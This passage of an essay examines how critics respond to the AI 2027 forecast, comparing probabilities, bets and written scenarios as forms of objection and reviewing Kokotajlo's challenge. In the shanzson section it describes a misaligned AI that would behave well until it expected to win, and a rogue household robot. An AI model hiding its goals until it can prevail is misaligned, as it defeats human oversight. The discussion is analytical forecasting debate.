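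| A probability | A clearly defined event | How far the critic disagrees |
| A bet | An event, a stake and a judge | Roughly how confident the critic is |
| A one-page scenario | A starting point and an order of events | Whether those events could plausibly follow one another |
| A full scenario | A view on nearly everything | How the critic's opinions fit together |

The table goes roughly from least work to most, with exceptions. Anyone can propose a bet in a minute, while finding a serious error can take weeks. Quick criticism can also miss a lot. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* admits that its author, who had put the chance of accelerating doublings at about zero, missed the full extent of the curve's oddness and several other problems that titotal found.

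Even a full scenario can be written fairly quickly. *[Your name]'s AGI scenario*, a workshop template, gives participants 35 minutes to describe how someone creates the first AGI and 40 minutes to describe what happens next. The organisers ask for a best guess and accept that anything so specific will be inaccurate. They use scenarios because they have found that thinking about a concrete future brings out interesting disagreements.

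The template has 14 main questions, including whether anyone steals the AGI, what goals it has and who ends up with the resources in space. The session allows just over five minutes for each, so an expert on air filters would spend almost all of it on other subjects. This is fine for a workshop, where people want to discover what they disagree about, but it's a poor way to collect an objection the expert can already explain.

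Yitzi's *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, the story in which three shocks delay the intelligence explosion, was the kind of response the AI Futures Project had hoped for. The project's round-up of reactions introduces it with "Okay, now we're talking." But the project's reply discussed only how likely each shock was and how likely it was that at least one would happen. Yitzi could have raised the same issue by listing the shocks with a probability for each. But perhaps Yitzi thought of combining the shocks only while writing the story, or perhaps nobody would have noticed a list.

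The same round-up discusses a criticism that consisted mostly of one number. Azeem Azhar had calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The project replied that the computing power used for the largest AI grows about fourfold each year, so the delay would probably be a few months at most. The arithmetic supports this. With a fixed budget, a 17% rise in costs cuts computing power by a factor of 1.17, and growth at that rate makes up the loss in

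ln 1.17 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.11 years,

or about six weeks.

A short scenario is more useful than a single probability when the objection is about how events affect one another. Anton Leicht argued that AI progress will tend to slow itself down, partly because companies need successful products to justify ever larger investments. The project answered that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for that long. Who is right depends on when the companies would run short of money, how far their research would have got by then, and what they could show investors. A one-page scenario that put dates on those events would test Leicht's objection.

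### Has the challenge drawn out more criticism?

At least one person, shanzson, wrote a scenario because of Kokotajlo's challenge to Buterin. The scenario, *shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, follows the race ending until early 2028, when a household robot running on the misaligned Agent-4 kills someone. The outcry forces OpenBrain to pause. After more accidents, and a pandemic started by a rival AI company, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop for several years.

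Kokotajlo thanked shanzson for taking up the challenge, but thought the story became implausible when it reached early 2028. He argued that a misaligned AI would have no reason to murder people at home, because people would then shut it down, and that it would instead do its job well until it expected to win. shanzson replied that hackers, bad training or plain mistakes could still make a robot dangerous.

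Writing the story exposed an assumption behind shanzson's optimism, that dangerous AI will cause a public disaster before it's capable enough to avoid one. This is a good result for the challenge. But Kokotajlo explained his objection in a few paragraphs, and writing another scenario wouldn't have made it stronger.

Other people sent in scenarios too. In the same discussion, someone who appears to be Kokotajlo said they had read most of the submissions and apologised for not having written up the results yet. It's hard to judge the prize without knowing how many entries there were or how good they were.

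There is little sign that the original invitation discouraged ordinary criticism. The project's early round-up discusses at least eight critics who objected without writing a scenario, and only one, Yitzi, who wrote one. In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin was already describing a "large volume of responses". All of this came before Kokotajlo's more personal challenges, so it can't show what effect those challenges had.

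A third commenter on Davis's post doubted that social pressure would produce more scenarios. People who feel obliged to write one might do so, or they might avoid the discussion, even if they would have contributed something else of value. The commenter who defended Kokotajlo had seen no evidence that his requests had substantially reduced criticism. That is only weak reassurance, because nobody sees the criticism that people decide not to post.

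Pressing critics to write their own scenario may also be unnecessary. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz suggests that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to publish a wrong answer at length, then listen and improve the model. titotal's critique was thoughtful criticism of this kind, with code that others could check, and titotal gave the forecasters a chance to respond.

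Hundreds of people reviewed drafts of AI 2027, so the AI Futures Project could test how asking for an alternative scenario affects the criticism it receives. Before publishing another scenario, it could ask a random half of its reviewers for objections only and the rest for objections plus a one-page alternative. It could then compare how many people in each group replied and how many of their replies led to a correction.
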